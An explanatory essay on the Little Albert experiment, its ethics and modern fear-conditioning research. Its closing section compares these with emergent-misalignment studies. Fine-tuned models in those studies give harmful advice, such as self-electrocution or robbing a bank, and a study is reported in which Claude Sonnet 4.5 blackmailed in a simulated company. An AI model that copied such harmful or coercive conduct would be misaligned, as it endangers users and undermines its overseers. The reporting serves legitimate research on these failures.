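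If Albert was Merritte, this reasoning is strong, because even a careless researcher would probably notice that a baby had a swelling head and could not see. But Digdon and colleagues point out that it also counts against the identification. If nobody at the hospital could have missed the illness, yet Watson called the baby one of the best developed ever brought there, the simplest explanation is that he was describing a different baby.

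Powell and colleagues add that Watson sold a film in which people from the hospital could have recognized the child, which would have been a great risk if he was hiding the baby's illness. This is a reasonable point, though Watson did take risks. He had to resign from Johns Hopkins in October 1920 because he would not give up his affair with Rayner.

Digdon and colleagues think Watson's reputation made the new charge easier to believe. In 1974 a textbook author, James McConnell, wrote that the university had really dismissed Watson for secretly recording his own bodily responses during sex with Rayner. This claim rested on rumor, but other textbooks repeated it for up to a decade. The story of the sick baby spread much faster, and one introductory textbook had included it by 2014.

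If Albert was Barger, the accusations that Watson chose a sick child and lied about his health are unfounded. Watson still misreported the experiment by leaving out sessions and exaggerating the results when he retold it. Powell and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a less serious charge than fraud, but it still misinformed his readers.

### Charges that hold for either child

Whichever baby Albert was, Watson and Rayner deliberately frightened him. Science News calls the study "a carefully planned form of child abuse". That is a modern judgment, and the American Psychological Association had no formal code of ethics until 1953. Medical researchers of the time did far worse to children in institutions. Fridlund and colleagues describe a Boston physician who in 1896 put needles into the spines of more than 45 sick infants just to study the procedure. They write that Watson's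 methods were mild by comparison.

People at the time objected to such research. Campaigners against experiments on humans protested about the Boston punctures, and some of Watson's visitors thought his own work was hard on the babies. Beck and colleagues found no sign of a public outcry over Albert, but in 1928 Watson defended such experiments against the charge of cruelty, writing that they would be "worth all they cost if through them we can find a method" of removing fear.

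By that standard the experiment on Albert failed, since Watson and Rayner did not try to remove his fear. Mary Cover Jones found methods that seemed to work, but with children such as Peter, whose fears no experimenter had caused. Jones credited Watson's work with Albert as an inspiration, which Watson could cite in its defense. But she needed only the idea that fears can be unlearned, and did not need anyone to frighten a healthy baby first.

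Whichever child was Albert, his mother's consent is doubtful, even if Watson paid her. Both candidates' mothers were unmarried and lived and worked in the hospital. Fridlund and colleagues describe how doctors prized wet nurses' milk but despised the women, whom one professor called "one part cow and nine parts devil". They argue that Arvilla Merritte could not freely refuse, because her son was receiving expensive treatment that she could not afford. Pearl Barger's son needed no such treatment, but she was 16 in January 1920 and might have lost her job and her home if she had refused a professor.

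Watson and Rayner are also responsible for how they used Albert's last month. They knew he would soon leave, but they spent the month seeing whether his fear would last instead of trying to remove it. The last session fell on the day he left. Barger's mother may have left sooner than they expected, which would partly excuse them, but they had chosen to use the time this way. Although his fear had probably faded a good deal by then, they believed that such fears last, and they let him go without trying to treat it.

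## What controlled experiments have since shown about learned fear

Albert's case left open whether pairing an object with something frightening teaches fear, whether the fear spreads and whether adult phobias begin this way. Experimenters have since tested all three ideas, mostly on adults who agreed to receive mild electric shocks. They have good evidence that people learn to react to a signal that predicts something unpleasant, and that the reaction spreads to similar things. Watson's account of phobias has much less support.

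### One signal with a shock, one without

The usual method is differential conditioning, which Harold Jones and Elsie Bregman used in early forms in the 1930s. The experimenter now typically shows two signals on a screen, such as a small ring and a large ring. The danger signal often ends in a shock and the safe signal never does. The experimenter measures learned fear by the difference between the two reactions, since general jumpiness would raise both. *How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin*, a 2024 review, describes how the experimenter may then test whether the reaction generalizes or try to extinguish it.

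Experimenters mostly rely on three measures. The first is skin conductance, the sweat response that Harold Jones recorded, which can rise with attention as well as with fear. The second is startle, measured by electrodes under the eye that record how hard people blink at a sudden burst of noise. People blink harder when they are afraid, and attention affects the blink less than it affects sweating. The third is people's rating of how likely a shock seems. A threat response on any of these measures is not the same as felt fear. Vervliet and Boddez add that people can remember an unpleasant event without being fearful, although researchers sometimes write "fear memory" when they mean a fearful reaction.

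Lissek, Biggs and colleagues (2008), in *Generalization of conditioned fear-potentiated startle in humans*, trained 20 healthy adults in this way. They showed each ring twelve times and ended nine of the danger ring's showings with a shock to the wrist. The danger ring was the largest of the set for half the participants and the smallest for the other half, so a natural dislike of big rings could not explain the result. Before training, participants reacted alike to both rings. Afterwards, they blinked harder at the danger ring and rated their anxiety at 8.2 out of 10 for it, compared with 1.9 for the safe ring.

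So Watson was right that people can acquire this kind of reaction through pairing. But the adults in this experiment had help that Albert did not, because they had been told they might learn to predict the shock.

### Separating learning from sensitization

An unpaired control group separates learning from sensitization more directly. In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter randomly assigns 90 adults to three groups of 30 and scores each person's reaction to a blue light from 0 to 20, before and after a session. One group sees the light ten times and gets no shocks. The unpaired group sees it ten times and gets ten shocks, always minutes apart from the light. The paired group also sees it ten times, and each light ends in a shock.

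| Invented group | Reaction before | Reaction after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Light and shocks, unpaired | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Light and shocks, paired | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The paired group rose by 9 points, and the unpaired group, which had just as many shocks, rose by 4, so the pairing added 9 − 4 = 5 points. The group without shocks rose by 1, perhaps from growing uneasy in a strange room, which leaves 4 − 1 = 3 points for sensitization. An experimenter who tested only the paired group, as Watson and Rayner tested only Albert, would credit all 9 points to the pairing.

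This arithmetic holds only if the three influences add together and the unpaired group learned nothing about the light. But if shocks never come near the light, people may learn that it means safety and react to it less. The 3 points would then understate sensitization, and the 5 would overstate learning. Some experimenters therefore scatter the shocks at random, so that the light predicts neither shock nor safety.

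The size of the groups matters too. Suppose the rise varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an experimenter compared one paired person with one unpaired person, the gap between them would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points, which is larger than the 5-point effect. With 30 people in each group, the standard deviation of the gap between the averages would be 5 × √(2/30), or about 1.3 points, so the effect would be easy to distinguish from chance. A single comparison baby would have helped Watson and Rayner, but not enough to settle the matter.

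### Graded rings

Lissek and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far the reaction spreads. After the training they showed ten rings, from 2 to 4.7 inches across in steps of 0.3 inches. The danger ring still came with a shock half the time, so that the fear would not fade during the test, but the eight middle rings never did. They then averaged the reactions to neighboring rings, which left four steps between danger and safety.

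| Ring | Average blink (microvolts) | Share of the danger ring's extra reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | 32.8 | 100% |
| Two nearest rings | 26.7 | 63% |
| Next two | 21.9 | 35% |
| Next two | 18.6 | 15% |
| Two farthest rings | 19.8 | 22% |
| Safe ring | 16.1 | 0% |

The last column gives each ring's excess reaction over the safe ring as a fraction of the danger ring's excess. The reaction falls steeply at first and then levels off as the rings get further from the danger ring. Only the two rings nearest the danger ring differed clearly from the safe ring in statistical tests, though the next two came close. *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning*, a 2023 study of about 200 people, reports the same kind of slope in the startle response a day after training.

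Learned reactions do transfer, as Watson predicted in 1919, but in healthy adults they don't transfer very far. Watson and Rayner had written of a very large number of transfers from a single conditioned fear. They could not measure how quickly Albert's fear weakened as objects became less like the rat, because he saw most of the objects only once or twice on the day of the main test and the objects did not vary along a single dimension. It isn't clear, for example, whether a rabbit or a sealskin coat is more like a rat. Lissek and colleagues used rings that differed only in size, and they still needed 20 people and dozens of trials each to get a fairly smooth curve.

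Pavlov had explained the slope by supposing that excitation spreads across the surface of the brain, so that a stimulus gets less of it the farther its place in the brain is from that of the trained stimulus. Vervliet and Boddez describe how Carl Hovland undermined this explanation in 1937. He found a slope for the pitch of tones, which the brain lays out in order, and a similar one for loudness, which it does not.

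### Anxious people and unreliable measures

Experiments with the same rings suggest that fear spreads farther in some people than in others. Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) compared 19 patients with panic disorder, who have repeated sudden attacks of intense fear, with 19 healthy adults. In the healthy group, the startle response spread only to the rings nearest the danger ring. In the patients, it spread three steps out of four. The patients already had the disorder, so the wider spread could be a result of it rather than a cause.

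Researchers would like to use such differences to pick out people at risk, but the measures may not be good enough. In *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025) tested the usual ways of scoring a person's slope on two samples of healthy people, of 1,175 and 256. They scored each person twice, once from the first half of the test and once from the second. The two scores agreed moderately for ratings and poorly for skin conductance. None of the scores was related to answers on anxiety questionnaires.

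Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a link between wide generalization and anxiety, though results differed greatly between studies. Jaswetz (2025) raises a similar concern about fear learning itself, where links between conditioned responses and an anxious temperament do not always replicate and are based largely on skin conductance measurements.

Ratings look less dependable over longer periods. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, a 2026 study protocol, summarizes work in which people repeated the test after one or two weeks. Their skin responses were fairly consistent, but their expectations of shock were less so. Another team found stable differences between people over eight months, though these accounted for only 17 to 34 per cent of the variation. Perhaps people remember how the task works when they return, and this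 changes their ratings.

These problems affect the average slope less, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out over a group, but they make it very hard to say anything about one person. Watson and Rayner guessed that a less stable child would have kept his fears at full strength. Even with modern equipment, a psychologist would struggle to test that guess on a single child.

### Fear that follows meaning

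People can also learn to fear a whole category of things. Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011), in *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, showed 24 adults 40 pictures of animals and 40 of tools. For some participants, half the animal pictures ended in a shock and the tools were safe. For the others it was the reverse. Because no picture was repeated, participants could predict shocks only by category, which they learned to do within the first ten pictures of each kind. They also sweated more at pictures from the category paired with shocks. In a surprise test the next day, they recognized more pictures from that category, including ones that had not come with a shock.

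Dunsmoor and colleagues acknowledge that tools tend to have straighter lines than animals, so appearance may have contributed to the results. They tried to limit this by including fish, birds and insects as well as four-legged animals. *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* handles the problem better by using categories that did not exist before the experiment. The experimenters used a matching task to teach people that certain arbitrary items belonged together, then paired one item with a shock. People came to expect a shock from the other items in its group too, and their skin responses to those items also rose.

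More recent results are weaker. Zaman, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog*, ran a registered report, a study that a journal agrees to publish before the results are known. They gave 74 adults shocks with pictures of three birds or three mammals and then showed them new members of the same category. In their ratings, people expected more shocks from the new members than from new animals of the safe category, but their skin responses did not differ, so only the ratings suggest that the fear spread.

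Zaman and colleagues were mainly checking a claim from Dunsmoor and Murphy's *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized* (2014). In that study, fear spread more easily from typical members of a category, such as a sparrow, to atypical ones, such as a penguin, than the other way round. Zaman and colleagues tested twice as many people and found no such asymmetry. They replaced six participants who failed to learn which pictures predicted a shock, so their result applies only to people who learned this.

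The effect weakens further when the link is indirect. In *Semantic structures facilitate threat memory integration throughout the medial temporal lobe* (2024), Cooper, Hennings and colleagues showed 35 adults pictures of animals with one shape and pictures of tools with another, then paired one of the shapes with a shock. When new animals and tools appeared, people on average neither sweated more at the category linked to the shape paired with the shock nor expected more shocks from it. They did remember the earlier pictures from that category better, and scans showed changes in how their brains responded to it.

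All these participants already knew what an animal was, or had just learned which items went together. Dunsmoor and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know two things are connected would not carry a fear from one to the other. If so, Albert, at eleven months, more likely reacted to how things looked and felt than to the idea of a furry animal.

### How long the reaction lasts

Watson believed that conditioned fears last for life. Fears conditioned in the laboratory last for days, at least, but fade quickly if nothing bad follows the danger signal. In *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, the researchers trained people on one day and tested them again on the third. Skin responses were still higher to the danger signal than to the safe signal at first, but the difference disappeared by the end of the session.

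A fear that has faded may return. After Hovland had extinguished a conditioned skin response, he switched off the lights in the room and the response came back. This makes Albert's weak reactions in the lecture room harder to interpret, because a change of setting can revive a reaction as well as weaken it. Experiments with mild shocks cannot show whether the fear caused by a severe fright lasts for decades, and no ethics committee would permit an experiment that could test this.

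### Snakes, spiders and flowers

Researchers have also tested preparedness, the hypothesis Seligman had used Albert's case to support. According to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (2022), the hypothesis predicts that people should learn prepared fears faster, lose them more slowly, and be unable to drop them when told that the danger is over.

From 1975 the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues used differential conditioning to test whether prepared fears fade more slowly. They paired shocks with pictures of snakes or spiders for some people and with neutral pictures, such as flowers, for others. When the shocks stopped, the skin responses to snakes and spiders took longer to fade. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed an evolved "fear module" to explain such results. They argued that it reacts automatically to threats that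 recurred during evolution, is largely outside conscious control, and depends on a brain circuit centered on the amygdala.

Other laboratories had trouble replicating this result. In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether reactions to snakes and spiders fade more slowly. Only 10 of the 27 tests they tabulated gave statistically significant evidence that they do. The reviewers concluded that preparedness does not explain where phobias come from.

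Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects to counting how many studies found an effect and how many did not. Small studies often miss a real but small effect, so finding no effect in most of them is not evidence that none exists. He estimated that the kind of picture explained about 3.5 per cent of the relevant variation in people's responses, or about 1.2 per cent without the studies from Öhman's group. Detecting the smaller effect reliably would take between 100 and 230 people. The typical study had 54, enough to detect it between a quarter and half of the time.

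Del Giudice also looked at the pattern of the positive results and judged that selective publication could not account for all of them. His reading seems the better one, but a preparedness effect this small can hardly explain why so many people fear snakes and so few fear flowers, and he concedes that it may be too weak to account for phobias.

In Dunsmoor and colleagues' study, participants learned to fear animals and tools equally well. This is only mild evidence against preparedness, because the researchers deliberately left out snakes and knives.

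### Other ways to acquire a phobia

In 1977 Stanley Rachman, who had once cited Albert as a model of how phobias start, argued that conditioning was only one of three ways people acquire fears. They may also learn a fear by watching someone who is afraid, or by being told that something is dangerous.

Laboratory work supports both. Cook and Harris, who had produced a skin response just by announcing a shock, could also end one immediately by announcing that there would be no more shocks. *Anxiety Sensitivity Moderates the Association Between Father-Child Relationship Security and Fear Transmission* describes a protocol for studying how fear passes from parent to child. A parent sees a lamp of one color eight times and gets a shock five of those times, while a lamp of another color never comes with a shock. The experimenters have also filmed strangers doing the same procedure with a third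 color, so they can compare what a child learns from a parent with what it learns from a stranger. Vincent, a boy Mary Cover Jones studied, had apparently learned his fear of the rabbit from another child in much the same way.

It is much harder to find out how real phobias begin. In 1981 Lars-Göran Öst and Kenneth Hugdahl asked phobic patients how their fears had started. More than half described a conditioning experience, about one in six described learning the fear by watching someone else, and one in ten had heard or read something frightening. These answers give Watson fairly good support, but the patients were adults recalling events from years before, and they had good reason to look for a frightening experience that would explain their phobia.

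In 1993, Ross Menzies and J. Christopher Clarke asked the parents of 50 children who were afraid of water how the fear began. Only one child's fear seemed to have begun with direct conditioning, and most parents said their child had been afraid from the first contact with water. But parents can be wrong, and they may not have been there when something frightened the child.

Records made before anyone knows who will develop a fear avoid this problem. In 1998, Richie Poulton and colleagues used such records from a large group of New Zealanders followed since birth. Children who had been hurt in a serious fall before the age of nine were no more likely than others to fear heights at eighteen, and if anything less likely. Bold children may climb more and therefore fall more, which would explain the result without showing that falls never teach fear. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the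 idea that fear of heights usually starts with a painful fall. Conditioning is probably one of several causes of phobias, and its share seems to differ between kinds of phobia.

### Infants and young children

There is less evidence about learned fear in infants, the age group that interested Watson most. The eyeblink experiment and Harold Jones's work on skin responses show that infants can learn what a signal predicts, but not that they come to fear it.

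Experimenters know more about children aged about three and older. Gao and colleagues followed 200 children from the age of three to the age of eight. At three, the children already showed conditioned skin responses, which grew stronger with age. *Development of a novel startle response task in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* used their 2010 report as a model, along with eight other studies of conditioning in children and adolescents.

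Fear-conditioning experiments with children have to make the learning easy and the unpleasant event mild. In *Differential Associations of Deprivation and Threat With Cognitive Control and Fear Conditioning*, researchers showed young children a blue square and an orange diamond. One shape came with a loud sound in some blocks of pictures, and the other never did. The researchers showed each shape in blocks of ten, because small children are more likely to learn that way than when the shapes alternate, and had the children occasionally press a dot on the shape to keep them looking. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* describes other substitutes for electric shock, including a puff of air to the throat and a recording of a woman screaming. Participants learn the signal well with these and feel less dread beforehand. Researchers also still use loud noise,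 as Watson and Rayner did, but at a level meant to annoy rather than terrify.

Unlike Albert, the adults in Zaman and colleagues' experiment consented, and the experimenters adjusted the shock for each of them until it was annoying but not painful. They also excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder or a heart condition. Several men refused to take part in Bass and Hull's 1934 experiment because they objected to being shocked or to undressing. A baby can object only by crying or crawling away, which were the reactions Albert's experimenters were trying to produce.

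A scientifically sound repetition would be worse for the infants than the original was. Measuring the effect would take dozens of babies, and those in the unpaired group would have to hear the clang as often as the others. The experimenters would also have to make the infants properly afraid, for no benefit to them and with no guarantee that the fear could be removed, which would be unacceptable even with a parent's permission.

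Researchers can instead follow children who have frightening experiences anyway, such as falls, dog bites and injections, as Poulton and colleagues did. Without random assignment, these studies are less convincing than experiments, because children who get bitten may already have differed from those who do not.

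## An AI model trained on one narrow task, compared with Albert

Researchers can train a copy of a language model on one narrow task and then ask it thousands of questions about other subjects, whereas they cannot frighten dozens of infants to find out how far a learned fear spreads. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and that it then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

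The AI experiment did not involve fear, and AI researchers do not seem to have compared it with Albert's case. But both experiments raise the questions of whether narrow training caused the wider change and what determines how far such a change spreads.

### Insecure code and violent advice

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, then on examples of how a helpful assistant replies. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it uses to calculate each next piece of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw.

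Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, or argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means harmful or hostile to people, contrary to what the developers intended.

Betley and colleagues had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to Schreiber and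 Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues chose the eight afterwards because those questions showed interesting behavior. The 6 per cent rate is therefore the better guide to how often the effect appears.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither set produced the broad effect, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a smaller model specialized in programming.

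The security-course set served much the same purpose as an unpaired control. It tested whether training on a lot of faulty code changes a model, whatever the code is for. The models trained on faulty code for a course mostly did not change, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving people dangerous code without telling them.

### Which models change

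Researchers at OpenAI repeated the result within four months. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained three models on each set. Only the wrong answers produced misaligned models. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

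Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less general. They reproduced it in GPT-4o and tried 12 open-source models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained each model on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds to vary the chance elements of training. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what to do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence by ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

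Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs, and those two had more than 200 billion weights each. Another three showed the effect in only one run. The correlation between model size and the effect was .67, but it depends heavily on the few largest models.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the effect comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs that showed it, they found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task and was not yet significantly worse than the model trained on secure code. However, they picked each stopping point after seeing the results, and a difference too small to be significant may remain. They also trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent this meant losing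 much of what they had learned.

The difference between insecure code and the security-course code is also less reliable than it first seemed. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, on each. Before training, it gave no misaligned answers. Afterwards, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned with the insecure code and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent with the course code, the reverse of the earlier difference. At these low rates, the training may have disrupted the model's behaviour without teaching it anything specific about deceiving users.

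Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry in *Position*, which argues that research on humanlike failures in AI needs stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.52 per cent of the time after training on crude jokes about excrement and the like. Gupta and colleagues treat these figures as a baseline that other studies should have to exceed. Other researchers regard training on the same kinds of data as another cause of emergent misalignment. This disagreement resembles the one about sensitization in Albert's case.

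Domingues and colleagues dealt with this by pairing 12 of their 13 training sets with controls that had the same questions but good answers. They fine-tuned eight models and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, such as deception and discrimination. The control models barely changed, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not cause the effect, though strange data still might. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could misbehave in quite different ways. However, the researchers trained each model only once on each set, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a second run can come out differently.

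### Comparing the experiments

| | Albert | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | One infant | GPT-4o and many open models, some trained two or three times |
| Comparison group | None | Models trained on secure code, course code or good advice |
| Before training | Tested at nine months and again just before the first pairing | The original model answers the same questions |
| Scoring | Experimenters who expected a fear judged it by eye | Judge models apply a fixed threshold |
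| Repetition | Mostly failed from 1929 to 1934, with weaker noises and other objects | Succeeded in GPT-4o; mixed in open models trained on code |
| What counts as similar | Furry or hairy things | Harmful behavior on a different subject |

The number of answers can make the AI studies look larger than they are. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 completions from each trained model, which measure that model well but give little evidence about what another training run would produce. After training on insecure code, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale in one run and 2.06 points worse in the other, and only the second difference was significant. A second training run is the nearest equivalent to a second infant, and most of these studies have between one and three runs for each condition.

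The greatest advantage of the AI experiments is an unchanged baseline. The original GPT-4o still exists after a copy has been fine-tuned, so researchers can ask both the same questions on the same day. Albert could be compared only with his own earlier behavior, and both growing older and being tested could change him. Questions do not change a model's weights, so their order need not matter if each one starts a new conversation.

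Fixed scoring rules also improve on Watson and Rayner's labels "pronounced" and "slight", but they do not remove judgment. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. By contrast, a second observer can score only the few minutes of Albert's sessions that survive on silent film.

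Watson had predicted in print that a frightened child would fear other furry animals. Expectations were less likely to bias the AI researchers, because hardly anyone expected their result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict it.

Similarity is harder to define for a model than for Albert. Watson and Rayner could point to fur as a feature that the rat shared with other things they tested, but insecure code and advice to rob a bank have no visible feature in common. Domingues and colleagues therefore define the effect by difference, counting a harmful answer only if both the question and the answer fall outside the subject of the training. They sorted their test items into 15 subject areas and, for a model trained on insecure code, removed requests for malware. The same rule casts doubt on Schreiber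 and Goldstein's result with medical advice, as Schreiber and Goldstein partly acknowledge. Some of their test sentences concern human safety, so a model that completes them recklessly may only be doing what it learned to do, as Albert would be if he feared another rat.

### Pairing and the adjustment of weights

On the usual account, Albert learned to expect the noise, or at least something bad, when he saw the rat. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code involves no frightening event and nothing like the pairing of rat and noise. The training examples are the behavior the researchers want, and each training step adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar replies. Learning by watching and copying someone would be a closer human comparison than Albert's conditioning.

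The model also starts with far more than Albert did. It has trained on stories, arguments and confessions by many sorts of people, so it can already write like a liar or a villain. Many researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens this existing ability. A malicious character would give people secretly dangerous code, and the quickest way for fine-tuning to make such replies more likely may be to make the model write like that character on every subject.

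Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a second program to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns, called *features*, and looked for those that grew stronger after training on bad answers. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on text by morally questionable characters. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when they artificially strengthened this feature, and the fine-tuned models gave fewer when they weakened it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

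Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen before any harmful training. He had the model read identical replies after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. When he blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. When he added the pattern to the original model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn the narrow lesson without it spreading. Nadaf also tested only one model.

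Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment appeared unevenly across their test questions, and that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

If a learner's prior knowledge and tendencies determine how far a lesson generalizes, Albert's reaction to the rabbit may have depended more on an infant's existing wariness of large animals than on any likeness between a rabbit and a rat. But Albert, at eleven months old, had no stories to draw on, and nobody examined what was happening in his brain.

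Other researchers have asked why traits spread in *reinforcement learning*, where a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation states that the average level of a trait changes by its covariance with success, divided by average success. Suppose that half of a model's answers are blunt, that blunt answers score 0.6 on average and polite ones 0.4, and that training multiplies each kind in proportion to its score. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the average score is 0.5. The share of blunt answers grows by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent, even if nobody was scoring bluntness.

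*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports this pattern in a small simulation. A trait that went along with good answers became more common although it earned no reward, a trait that went along with bad answers became rarer, and a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They hope such measurements will let researchers test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative, and deal with the cause of a misaligned trait. In ordinary fine-tuning, Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data did more harm when he spread it over four subjects.

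The equivalent test with an infant would be to pair the noise with several animals and then show him a new one. Watson and Rayner paired it with the rat, the rabbit and the dog, but the only furry things they showed Albert afterwards were ones he had already seen.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

The insecure-code experiments measure harmful answers, but researchers at Anthropic have studied something closer to emotion in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, such as "afraid", and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a pattern, or *vector*, for each emotion.

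They then checked whether the vectors followed the meaning of a text or only its words. In one test, they gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the readings changed with it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also strengthened some vectors artificially. Strengthening "blissful" made the model more likely to choose an activity, and strengthening "hostile" made it less likely. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that in a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs normally, in 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and never when they did the opposite.

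The study measures how the model represents emotion concepts and how those representations affect what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model feels anything. It also does not show how a model could learn an emotion from experience, the way Albert learned to fear a rat, because they examined a model that had already been trained and did not pair one stimulus with another.

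The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross do not think the results amount to emotion, even in a functional sense. They point out that human fear has no single, consistent pattern in the brain, so a single "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of the word than like fear. They add that human emotions reorganize thinking by narrowing attention and speeding decisions, whereas the vectors only change what the model writes.

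Goldenberg and Gross's second argument goes further than the evidence. A language model recalculates how much weight to give each earlier word, so strengthening "afraid" might well narrow its attention to threats. The results they discuss mainly concern the model's output, so they cannot settle whether it does. Goldenberg and Gross say that evidence of such narrowing would change their minds.

Whether a language model can have an emotion depends largely on the definition. It cannot have one in Watson's sense, because it has no body. The "desperate" vector comes closer to Hebb's idea of an inner state that shows in behavior. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, only readings that rise and fall with the passage it is processing.

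### What Albert can add

Citing Albert as proof that the effects of narrow training spread is the weakest use of the case. There is little good evidence that his own fear spread to other things, and learned fears in adults mostly do not spread far. The case is also unnecessary here, because researchers have tested the claim directly on AI models and found that it holds for some models and some kinds of training.

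Albert's case might also illustrate how a narrow lesson spreads from one thing to others that resemble it. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this loosely. Training on insecure code damaged truthfulness in 13 runs but their wider measure of alignment in only seven, and passing off unsafe code as safe is itself a kind of deception. But *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a case that resemblance explains poorly. Researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, and it took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A taste in music does not resemble a hateful answer, but what the model had already learned about Hitler connects the two.

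The two also need different remedies. Albert's fear would probably have faded if he had kept seeing the rat without the noise, but a model does not change however many harmless questions people ask it, so someone has to train it again. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. Its experiments also produced an almost immediate recovery at first, but largely because the training replies differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

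Albert's case is most useful as a warning about how people test and retell such claims. Summerfield and others drew a similar lesson in a 2025 paper, cited by Gupta and colleagues, that compares studies of scheming AI with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. They argue that researchers in both fields attributed too many human traits to their subjects and relied too much on anecdotes. Gupta and colleagues do not conclude that the AI findings are false, and Albert's case would not justify that conclusion either. Betley and colleagues had the comparison groups that Watson and Rayner lacked, and other researchers repeated their main result within months.

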